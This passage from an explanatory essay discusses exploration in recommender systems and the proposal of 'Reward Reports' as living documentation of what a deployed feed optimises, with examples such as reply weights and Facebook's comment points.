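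Exploration addresses a different failure, in which the system underrates an item because very few people have seen it. The platform deliberately shows such items to some people and learns from their responses. *Impatient Bandits* describes a way to do this when the results take weeks to arrive.

Random exploration is much better at finding good items than at tracking one person's interests. If a person sees 40 posts a day and the system picks 1% of them at random, she sees about 146 random posts a year. Spread over 500 topics, that is one post per topic about every three and a half years. Responses from thousands of users can together show that a new video is good, but exploration at this rate would take far too long to show that one person has lost interest in cartoons. Exploration also measures only how people respond, so unfamiliar clickbait would still appear to be good.

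Neither method records why designers chose the reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert et al., 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating after the system is released. In it, they state what the system optimises, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. Gilbert and colleagues argue that existing documentation mostly describes a model or dataset at one moment, while a deployed system changes as people use it and as staff retrain it.

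In an entry for a feed, the team might explain that a reply has a weight of 5 because replies are supposed to indicate worthwhile conversation, and commit to reviewing the weight if survey ratings fall for posts with many replies. Such a record would show when a weight no longer serves its purpose, or when staff keep it for a different reason from the original. It would also include the reasons for changes like X's repeated adjustments to its "not interested" weight.

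Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports, including one for the film site MovieLens, but they didn't show that their framework improved any system. A Reward Report can't reveal harm that nobody thought to measure, and nobody has to act on what it records. Facebook's staff had documented many of the problems with the points it gave for comments, but managers still judged the proposed fixes by their effect on those points.
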